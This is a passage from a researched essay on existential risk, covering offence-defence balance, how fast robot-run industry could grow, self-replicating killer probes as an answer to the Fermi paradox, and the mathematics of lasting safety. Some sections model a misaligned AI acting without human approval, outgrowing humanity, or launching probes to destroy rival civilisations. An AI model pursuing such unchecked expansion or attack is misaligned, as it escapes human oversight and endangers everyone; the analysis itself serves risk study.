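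That answer seems good for investment or research, where an AI can report the results later, but it is weaker for a fight. If users want to approve important steps, each approval delays the defender, while an unaligned AI can act without asking anyone. People would also refuse to make some moves they fully understood, such as turning the Amazon into weapons. And Christiano's assumption concerns influence, which a group can retain while most of its members die, so showing that people would survive requires a stronger assumption.

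### How the balance changes with scale

Military researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence–defence balance. One measure is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides spend more, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favoured the attacker when spending was low and the defender when it was high enough.

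In an invasion, the effect of larger armies depends on whether the defender can cover the whole border. If both armies are tiny, neither can do much. As they grow, the attacker can gather a strong force at one point while the defender still has gaps elsewhere. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border firmly, further growth on both sides makes a breakthrough harder.

A small calculation shows the same pattern for software. Suppose that a program has 100 hidden flaws, and that each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

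1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Both sides are equally good at every step, yet the attacker's chances rise to near certainty before they fall. Better tools help the defender only when the search becomes almost exhaustive. In AISI's tests of late 2026, AI models broke into a well-protected network with nobody resisting. The results fit either the upper or the middle part of the table, but we can't tell which because the tests measured only the attack.

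Defence against replicators may resemble the invasion model, with a civilisation in greater danger while it is still building its shield and safer once the shield is complete. Freitas's full set of inspecting machines could visit every plant, animal and fungal cell about once a year, which would leave attackers few places to multiply. A set one-thousandth as large would need a thousand years for a single round, so most of the planet would go unchecked for centuries. But in both of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, what the defender has to cover stays the same size. An inventive attacker can enlarge it, as the airborne machines do by using the whole sky. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe's commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, left open how AI applications involving drone swarms and software flaws would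 affect the balance.

History offers some reassurance, though how much is disputed. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, pointed to a long record of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepted that this hints at some kind of stability, but objected that deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, and the great powers have not fought each other directly with them, perhaps for that reason. The record also could never include a weapon that killed everyone, because only a civilisation that still exists can study its own history.

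### How fast factories can multiply

Drexler and Freitas were writing about machines that nobody knew how to build. Researchers have since estimated how fast ordinary industry could grow if robots did all the labour. The published doubling times range from about a minute to eight years, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | Observation |
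| Yearly output of humanoid robots | 6 months | Production estimates for 2022–2025 |
| Yearly output of four-legged robots | 10 months | Production estimates for 2022–2025 |
| Yearly output of robotic arms | 8 years | Production estimates for 2022–2025 |
| A fully automated industrial economy | About 1 year | Calculation from US data for 2017 |
| Freitas's fastest plausible replicator | 1–2 minutes | Calculation for a machine nobody has built |

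The robot figures come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure because companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and sold most of them for research or publicity. They also looked at sudden jumps in demand. During the Second World War, the yearly growth of American tank production rose from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 4.5, which is a doubling about every five and a half months. This is probably the best available evidence of how fast human-run factories have increased production under extreme pressure.

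They think factories and gearboxes limit the production of humanoid robots. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Existing supplies of precision gearboxes would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. This forecast mostly leaves out robots that help build robots.

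In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can already do all human work at a competitive cost, but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. He uses US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and what equipment each industry owns. To these he applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it produces all its own inputs. He finds that American industry with robot workers could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

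Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories need new workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they make, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, they could put nearly all their output into growth. Raw materials hardly change the result, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. A few jobs that robots couldn't do would hardly change it either. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people.

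The annual doubling is a calculation for a hypothetical economy, based on inputs from a real one. It is an upper limit for the technology it assumes, because it supposes that all output goes towards further growth. Binder expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and then about two to double again. Denain and Rivière's bottlenecks would occur in those early years, so their forecast and his can both be right.

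Researchers at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI might change society, go further. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Robot factories then reproduce themselves about once a year, and microscopic manufacturing follows. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling every week, and whether a leading country could outgrow all the others combined. Weekly doubling is conjecture. The best evidence for it is that living things can double that fast, but they don't need to build heavy industry such as steelworks to do so.

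If Binder is right, the race between ordinary factories would be slow enough for people to take part in. Ten days' delay would let a rival grow by 2 per cent, and even a two-year head start would only mean four times the production. The danger would be that a misaligned AI gradually outgrew people. Binder calculates that an economy which reinvested half of its output, leaving the rest for people to use, would double every 20 months, while that of a misaligned AI with no people to support could double every 12. If people began with 99 times as much industry as the AI, it would still catch up in less than 17 years, assuming that neither side attacked the other and both kept growing. People could prevent this by consuming less, at least until they had dealt with the AI. A preference for comfortable lives, which Christiano assumes is a one-time disadvantage, can therefore become a permanent one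 if it slows growth every year.

A large difference in technology would end the contest much sooner. A factory economy that doubled once a year would grow by 8 per cent in the 40 days that the attacker in the earlier example took to multiply a trillionfold. Its 1,000 tonnes of protective machines would become 1,080, and the attacker would overtake them on the tenth day. A civilisation with ordinary factories could fight such a fast attacker only with the defences it had already built.

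### Building the defences first

One response is to develop protective technology before destructive technology arrives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known recent case for this in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralised and democratic. He wants more work on technologies like vaccines, clean indoor air and software that is hard to hack. These are much more modest than a planetary immune system, but an air filter has the advantage of being harmless if it fails or if hostile people get hold of it.

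It is less clear whether protective research requires dangerous research. *Engines of Creation* recommended practising both sides of the arms race, and a group that does so learns how to attack. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book that Freitas wrote with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, argues that efforts to block research on molecular machines would fail and mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences. Freitas had nevertheless called in 2000 for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial machines that forage and copy themselves, while allowing simulations to continue. The two positions are compatible, since someone can study how to detect a replicator without releasing one. But the book's argument depends on bans failing, because nobody would need the defences if a ban held everywhere.

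Binder doubts that people could hold back the automated economy in this way. He argues that a country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years, so some country would allow it. The same incentive doesn't obviously apply to machines that eat the biosphere, since nobody gets rich from those. An AI or a government might still build them as a threat, or find that machines it had built for mining could also eat the biosphere.

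Defensive acceleration might also take too long. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that the defences might not be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. If defenders could keep building at Binder's pace during a two-year cut, they would end up with four times as many protective machines. An attacker that doubled every day would match that fourfold increase in about two days.

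## Killer probes between the stars

Self-replicating machines that left the solar system could destroy life on planets that had never had any contact with their builders. Such killer probes are called berserkers, after the machines in a series of stories that the American writer Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963. His berserkers are intelligent doomsday weapons left over from a war between two alien species. They roam the galaxy trying to destroy all life, and their asteroid-sized bases build more of them.

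Twenty years later the deadly probe became a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars and is more than ten billion years old, so other civilisations have apparently had plenty of room and time to arise. Yet nobody has found a trace of one. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the problem over lunch in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* recounts how Michael Hart sharpened it in 1975 by starting from the absence of alien visitors on Earth, which he called "Fact A".

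The physicist Frank Tipler made the problem harder in 1980 by introducing self-replicating probes. A single civilisation would need to launch only one, which would travel to a nearby star, build copies of itself from an asteroid, and send them on to the next stars. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for such probes to fill the galaxy. Even at 17 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of Voyager 1, a probe would cross 100,000 light-years in about 1.8 billion years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so probes from an older civilisation should have arrived long ago.

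Most answers to the paradox require every civilisation to do the same thing, such as die young, stay at home or decide against probes. David Brin's *The Great Silence* (1983) points out that an answer based on deadly probes needs only one civilisation to send them. If one civilisation in 10,000 feared strangers enough to send machines to destroy them, all the others might vanish soon after they discovered radio. Brin's *Xenology* imagines a civilisation releasing something like Saberhagen's machines by accident. Milan Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) suggests that such probes could come from malevolent builders, who would have to be among the first civilisations in the galaxy, or from a random fault in one probe that its "offspring" inherit.

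People often confuse the berserker hypothesis with the dark forest hypothesis, which takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. In a dark forest, many civilisations are alive but keep silent because any of them might destroy a neighbour that revealed itself. Under the berserker hypothesis, there may be no civilisations left to hide, and the killer probes may have outlived their makers by a billion years. Silence is also a much better defence in the dark forest, since it doesn't help against probes that visit every star.

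### Why an AI would send them

An AI that controlled one planet would easily have enough energy to launch interstellar probes. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5×10^13 joules of kinetic energy. Humanity now uses that much energy about every two seconds. A probe able to fight would presumably weigh more, but it could build its weapons on arrival.

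The most obvious motive is to stop rivals from emerging. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies instrumental convergence to aliens, arguing that an alien civilisation would seek self-preservation and resources whatever its final goals. Another civilisation might build a superintelligence that competed for the same galaxies, and the easiest time to prevent this is before that civilisation leaves its home planet. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, treats contact as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. If the two sides play only once and know nothing about each other's behaviour, each tries to destroy the other.

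Attacking might not always be worthwhile, though. A target that survives learns that it has an enemy. The attacker also sees the target only as it was years ago, and the target may be much stronger by the time the probes arrive. The probes are also a danger to their sender, because they are armed, can multiply, and operate too far away to be corrected quickly. They could themselves become the rivals that the AI wanted to prevent. Ivliev expects a strategic AI to regard uncontrolled replication as a major risk and to keep its probes slow to multiply and easy to audit. The motive to attack is therefore strongest for an AI that is confident it can copy its aims without error.

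Probes that only gathered raw materials could also kill, by dismantling inhabited planetary systems along with the rest. They would be much easier to see than hunter probes that sat still and listened, because they would remove asteroids and planets and give off a lot of waste heat.

The remaining possibility is a malicious or corrupted instruction. An AI built to end all suffering would have a reason to visit every inhabited planet, and a weapon might outlive everyone who could order it to stop. A copying fault could also make a harmless explorer dangerous, although random faults are far more likely to break a machine than to give it a coherent plan. The most plausible dangerous fault is the loss of a restraint, such as the rule that stops a mining probe from mining inhabited planets.

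Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that wise civilisations would see these dangers and never build self-replicating probes. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) doubts that all members of a civilisation would act together. Once the technology is advanced enough, a very small group could build the probes illegally, so a ban would have to stop every such group in every civilisation.

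### How many hunters it would take

Killer probes could explain the silence only if they were numerous enough to notice every new civilisation, attacked each one before it could spread, kept doing so for billions of years, and left no traces that astronomers on Earth would have seen. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) analysed the scenario with game theory in a conference poster, *Hunters in the dark*.

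Simple probability gives a rough criterion for how many probes this would take. If probes lie scattered at random with density ρ, the chance that none lies within a distance r of a given civilisation is e^(−4πρr³/3). Suppose that the probes have three separate chances to catch each civilisation, at ranges r₁, r₂ and r₃. The chance that it slips past all of them is the product of three such terms. Multiplying by N, the number of civilisations, gives the expected number of escapes, which is less than one if

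ρ > (3/4π) × ln N / (r₁³ + r₂³ + r₃³)

For example, there might be 4 billion civilisations, with each range set at 50 astronomical units. That is 50 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, or about as far out as Pluto ever gets. The natural logarithm of 4 billion is about 22.1, so a sphere of that radius must contain 22.1/3, or about 7.4, probes on average, which means about seven in every planetary system. Even then, the expected number of escapes is one, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one civilisation gets away. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 8.9 probes per system.

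The required density of probes depends only weakly on the number of civilisations and far more on the probes' range. With only 1,000 civilisations, the criterion still requires 2.3 probes per system, whereas doubling the range cuts the required density to an eighth. If a probe could catch civilisations up to 50 light-years away, one for roughly every 300 stars would be enough at the density of stars near the Sun. But a radio signal takes 50 years to cover that distance, and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need another 500 years to reach its source.

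That delay could be fatal to the plan. As an invented example, let civilisations take a median of 200 years to get beyond the probes' reach, with a spread of σ = 0.25 in the natural logarithm of the time. After 550 years, only about one civilisation in 40,000 would still be vulnerable. Hunters close by could attack much sooner, but they would have to be very quick. For an attack after 100 years, the calculation is

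ln(100/200) / 0.25 ≈ −2.77

About 0.28 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.77 standard deviations below the mean, so that is the chance that any one civilisation has already escaped. The chance that at least one of 1,000 has escaped is 1 − 0.9972^1000, or about 94 per cent.

| Probes attack after | Chance that a given civilisation escapes | At least one of 1,000 escapes | At least one of 4 billion escapes |
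|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 68 million | 0.0015% | Almost 100% |
| 75 years | 1 in 23,000 | 4% | Almost 100% |
| 90 years | 1 in 1,400 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 100 years | 1 in 360 | 94% | Almost 100% |

The figures for early escapes depend on the exact shape of the curve, which nobody has data on, but the general difficulty does not. To catch every civilisation, the probes must be quicker than the fastest-developing one that ever arises, and a typical civilisation's pace is little guide to how quick that is.

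If one civilisation in 10,000 launches killer probes, a galaxy that has produced a million civilisations may contain a hundred rival kinds, unless the earliest kind destroyed all the later builders in time. Rival kinds would probably end up using all the available resources, because a kind that keeps its numbers low to stay hidden will lose to one that turns more asteroids into probes. Each kind therefore has to match the others' expansion until nothing is left to convert, and by then the probes would be conspicuous. So a galaxy full of killers can stay quiet only if there is a single kind of probe or if machines many light-years apart can enforce a truce. Brin's observation that one exception is enough makes a single kind less likely.

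### Probes that eat probes

In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some self-replicating probes would mutate into predators of other probes. Probes are made of refined materials, so eating one may take less effort than mining an asteroid. If predators kept the numbers down, that might explain why nobody has seen any probes. It might also protect young civilisations by destroying some of the killer probes.

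Wiley objects that predators would rarely catch their prey. Probes can hardly chase one another between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and a predator has to stop and copy itself just as its prey does. If probes spread outwards from a home star in a growing disc, a predator that arises on the eastern side cannot overtake those heading west before they reach the galaxy's edge. It can only leave an unvisited region behind it, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". Enough predators in enough directions could surround the home star, but another civilisation's probes might then fill the gap.

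Wiley also thinks that dangerous mutations would be rare. Probes would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times to visit every star. The cells in a human body divide about 100,000 times as often in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. This comparison understates the danger a little, because a tumour normally dies with its host, while a single runaway probe might spread across the galaxy. Wiley also sets aside the possibility that malevolent builders would release dangerous probes on purpose.

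Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model populations of predators and prey. He placed 500 simulated stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, linked them into a network, and let both kinds of probe travel along the links. In his basic case, each star could support 20,000 prey probes without predators. If travel between stars is ignored, his equations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Predation removes 95 per cent of the prey, but a thousand probes around every star would still leave the paradox unsolved. Forgan calls this answer "weak at best, and in effect not a solution at all".

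His predators starve when they run out of prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic, since a machine that learns to eat other probes would probably not forget how to mine. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the growth rate of the prey, β the rate at which predators eat them, and B the rate at which prey mutate into predators. Predators gain δ from each meeting with prey, break down at rate γ, and grow at rate A from raw materials. If A is larger than γ, the predator population y keeps growing even with no prey to eat, and the prey start to decline once y exceeds (α − B)/β. In Chen and colleagues' example, the original probes die out and the predators go on growing exponentially, about three-quarters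 as fast as the originals would have grown alone.

Predation therefore replaces one population of machines with another, so it is a poor defence for anyone living in the galaxy. Even if the new machines do not inherit an instruction to kill civilisations, a probe that no longer recognises related probes and uses them as raw material might do the same to a young civilisation's satellites and cities.

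### Copies of copies

Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that self-replicating probes wear out before they get far. Machines cut, weld and measure imperfectly. If slightly faulty machines build the next generation, the faults can grow until copying fails, which biologists call an error catastrophe. This can happen even if the software contains no errors.

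In Kowald's toy model, each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's function. Copying stops when function falls to 10 per cent, which happens after about 45 generations (0.95^45 ≈ 0.1). With 5 light-years between stars, the probes can get no further than 225 light-years from home. They also slow down as they deteriorate, so the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000.

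The range is extremely sensitive to the quality of the copying, as a few more values in the same model show:

| Function kept at each copy | Generations before copying stops | Greatest distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 99% | 229 | 1,150 light-years |
| 99.9% | 2,300 | 11,500 light-years |
| 99.99% | 23,000 | 115,000 light-years |

The last of these is more than the width of the galaxy's main disc. Deterioration also isn't inevitable. Kowald accepts that the error rate stabilises above a critical level of accuracy, as it does in living cells, whose ancestors have copied themselves for billions of years.

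His argument is really that nobody would think such accuracy worth the effort. Quality control makes probes larger and slower to build, and he assumes that mortal builders care little about stars their probes will reach only after tens of thousands of years. That may be a fair guess about explorers, but it is much weaker for an AI that doesn't age, and weaker still for one that wants to stop every rival in the galaxy, because probes that failed after 225 light-years would miss nearly all its possible rivals.

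Ellery replies that engineers could prevent the catastrophe. Error-correcting codes would protect the plans, and precise measurement and calibration would stop the tools from drifting. He would also limit the number of generations, much as ordinary human cells can divide only so many times. Someone building killer probes might leave that limit out, and a fault could remove it. If Ellery is right about the engineering, copying errors do not explain why the galaxy seems empty, and they would not protect anyone from a careful attacker.

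### What a silent sky counts against

The silence is decent evidence against efficient killer probes that have operated nearby for a long time. If there were enough probes to catch every civilisation, several should be in our own solar system, yet people have sent out radio signals for about a century without being attacked. If there were too few to have reached us, older civilisations would probably have escaped them, and we should be able to see those civilisations or their machines. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that if probes could destroy civilisations elsewhere, they would very likely have found and destroyed humanity already, even if they replicated slowly.

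Probes further away are harder to exclude. Suppose a probe waits for radio signals and then travels towards their source at a tenth of the speed of light. If it starts d light-years away, our signals take d years to reach it, and it takes another 10d years to arrive. After a century of broadcasting, our survival rules out such probes only within about 9 light-years, a region that contains just a handful of stars. The evidence against probes that attack all life is much stronger, because Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, which a distant telescope could detect, for more than two billion years.

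Not having found a probe is weaker evidence of absence than not having met an active killer. Freitas (1983) argued that people had searched the solar system far too little to say that it contained no alien machines. Since then, the Dawn spacecraft has visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, and Kowald notes that it found no sign of a probe. But Ellery thinks that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell apart from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which a nuclear reactor might have left behind.

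Astronomers have also looked for galaxies whose machines turn much of the starlight into waste heat. Ivliev reports that a survey using the WISE infrared telescope found no obvious case. This counts strongly against probes that consume everything. But he expects an AI to expand with a few small machines that use little power, and the survey is hardly any evidence against those.

Our own survival biases some of this evidence. In a galaxy where killers destroyed 999 of every 1,000 young civilisations within a century of their first broadcast, the survivors would look back on a peaceful century, just as they would in a galaxy without killers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers would say that a peaceful past gives the survivors no evidence either way, because only survivors can look back. Others would say that it is still evidence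 for a galaxy without killers, because a civilisation there was far more likely to last this long. On the first view, the century since our first broadcasts and the two billion years of oxygen lose most of their weight as evidence.

The bias doesn't affect evidence about places where we could have seen an attack and lived. Killers could have overrun a distant galaxy and we would still be here to observe it, so the infrared searches still count as evidence. So does the search for dormant probes on asteroids, since people can exist alongside them. However, the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues point out that civilisations like ours can arise only where fast expanders have not yet arrived. We might therefore see an empty sky even if such expanders were on their way. A wave of probes that started a million light-years away and travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive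 only about 10,000 years after the first light from its launch.

How much we can infer about future AIs from the silence depends on how many earlier civilisations built a superintelligence. If 1,000 superintelligences had arisen within reach of us, and we were sure that none had sent killer probes, we could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any given one doing so was below about 0.3 per cent. If only three had arisen, we could not rule out a chance of 60 per cent at that confidence level, because the chance that none of the three would send probes would still be 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord have argued that biology is uncertain enough that humanity is quite plausibly alone in the observable universe. In that case no earlier AI has faced the choice, and we cannot infer from the silence what one would decide. An AI built on Earth might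 conclude from the same silence that it had no rivals worth hunting, or that nobody could stop it.

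## What a permanently safe state would require

A civilisation can be destroyed by something it built itself, even if no alien probe ever finds it. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that people must first reach existential security, where risk is low and stays low. He treats the total risk over all future time as a budget that every generation uses part of and none can replenish.

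### How risk adds up

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time for a civilisation that has survived so far. Over a very short time dt, the chance of surviving is 1 − λdt. To survive a long period, a civilisation has to survive every short one within it, so these chances multiply. The product of many numbers just below 1 depends on the sum of the small risks, which gives the chance of surviving until time t:

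S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

The integral is the total hazard between now and t. If it grows without limit, as it does under any constant hazard above zero, however low, the chance of survival falls to zero. If it never exceeds some finite number H, the chance of surviving for ever is at least e^(−H), which is above zero. Permanent survival therefore requires the hazard to fall fast enough for the total to stay finite.

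For example, a civilisation with a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a century has a 0.999^10,000 chance of lasting 10,000 centuries, or about 0.005 per cent. Another civilisation faces ten times that risk this century, 1 per cent, but its risk halves every century afterwards. Its risks add up to 2 per cent (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so it has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

The dividing line is close to a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t. Adding up 1/t from time 1 to time t gives ln t, which grows very slowly but without limit, while adding up 1/t² gives 1 − 1/t, which stays below 1. In the table, n is the century number, starting from 1.

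| Risk in each century | Chance of lasting a million years | A trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 0.005% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by n | 91% | 79% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% divided by n² | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One in a trillion, constant | Almost 100% | 99% | 0 |

Some patterns of risk that make eventual extinction certain still give a civilisation a very good chance of surviving for any period that matters. If the risk in century n is 1 per cent divided by n, the chance of survival takes about 10^30 centuries to fall to one half. The bottom row shows a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year, which lowers the chance of survival by only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. By standard estimates, the last ordinary stars will burn out in about 100 trillion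 years. At that constant risk, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving until then.

So absolute safety is a much stricter standard than safety that is good enough for a finite universe. The weaker standard requires only that the total risk until the universe ends be small, so the risk per century need not keep falling if it is already tiny. Even this is very demanding. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years requires an average risk of about one in 95 million per century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If that is roughly the risk for a whole century, it has to fall by a factor of about 16 million.

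### The time of perils

Ord thinks such a fall in risk is possible. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. On this view, risk is high now but will drop to a low level if people survive the next few centuries.

Ord argues that constant effort could make risk fall over time, partly because some precautions keep working. An institution that watches for new dangers, or a better understanding of them, also reduces risk in later centuries. He also suggests that the number of dangerous technologies may be limited. If 20 remain to be invented and each has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation when it arrives, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98^20, or 67 per cent, after which no new ones would arrive.

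This calculation works for transition risks, which a civilisation faces once, while something new is arriving. Nuclear weapons pose a state risk, which continues as long as the weapons exist. If just one of the 20 technologies left behind a fixed yearly hazard, the total would again grow without limit. The calculation also fails if Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right and one of the technologies would almost certainly devastate any civilisation with ordinary policing.

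Wei Dai suggested, in the comments under Harris's *Summary* (2023), which describes a paper sceptical of the time of perils, that a civilisation could deal with state risks by developing nearly every technology physics allows. It could then build defences against every known threat and would no longer have to worry about new ones. He thought a lasting risk of 10 per cent a century would require a threat with no practical defence, such as vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physical state of space that would destroy everything it reached. He put the chance that any such threat exists at perhaps 20 per cent.

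That figure is a guess, but he gives a mechanism by which risk could fall and stay low. The mechanism's weak point is the assumption that knowing about a threat is enough to build an affordable defence. Defenders who understand a fast self-replicating machine perfectly can still lose to it if they start late or grow more slowly than it does.

### Becoming rich enough to be careful

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) is the best-developed attempt by economists to explain why risk might first rise and then fall. It begins with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A civilisation that keeps advancing passes through each level once, so its total risk depends on how long it spends at each. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, passing through it in 100 years instead of 200 raises the chance of survival from 82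 to 90 per cent.

Stopping technological progress permanently is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays above zero for ever. Returning once to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either, since people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. But faster progress helps only if a safer level of technology lies ahead, and the first model doesn't imply that one does.

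The second model supplies a reason. Let A be the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of this that they choose to consume. They give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for protection or by leaving risky technologies unused. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and α and β are positive. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. The first condition means that a civilisation could keep its consumption fixed, put all further growth into safety, and see the hazard fall. If β were no greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

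They also assume a planner who always makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, though this planner may care little about the distant future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner gives up none of it for safety, so the hazard rises. As people get richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

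Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that permanent survival is possible in their model only if γ is greater than 1. At γ = 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the civilisation's age, which is just too slow. With their other illustrative values, the hazard approaches 1/t per year, so each doubling of the civilisation's age would eventually halve its chance of still existing. This is far worse than the 1/n row in the table, where the starting risk was much smaller.

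Their main simulation uses γ = 1.5, in line with much of the economic evidence, and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now and in the long run halves roughly every 170 years. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

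The 65 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve clear, and the evidence for γ comes from people with today's incomes. Nobody has observed how much a civilisation thousands of times richer would give up for safety. The assumption that β exceeds α matters even more, because it implies that a civilisation can always buy safety.

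Speeding up technology can also do harm if protection doesn't speed up with it. In one of the paper's examples, technology grows as (1 + t)^k while protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, giving a hazard of (1 + t)^(k − 2). The total hazard over all time is finite if k is below 1, but if faster progress pushes k above 1, the total becomes infinite and the chance of permanent survival drops to zero. So the model doesn't support speeding up AI without also speeding up AI safety research. It doesn't support opposing regulation either, because much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation forward.

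The results are also less clear when the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it. Doing experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk if each carries the same risk whenever it takes place, but it raises the total if running many at once makes each more dangerous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, where faster growth raises the hazard. In one version the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so with steady growth it rises by the same amount every year, and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

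### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported. His paper *High risk, low reward* is mainly about how much it is worth doing to reduce existential risk. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after this one. A reader of Harris's summary worked out that an AI that permanently halved the risk would raise this to nine centuries. The distant future makes the present overwhelmingly important only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

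Each condition is demanding. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity's chance of survival is 64 per cent over two centuries, 11 per cent over ten, and about one in 70,000 over fifty. If the risk then dropped to 0.1 per cent a century, humanity could expect to survive roughly another 100,000 years, but would have almost no chance of lasting a million. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to his work, gives the example that even a risk of 0.001 per cent per thousand years leaves only a 0.0045 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

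Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a drop. One is growing wisdom, which he finds too vague. International unity, for example, might lead governments to count everyone's lives instead of only their own citizens'. For a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, this would make preventing extinction 20 times as important, a modest gain compared with the reduction in risk needed. He also doubts that governments could be much more patient than their voters.

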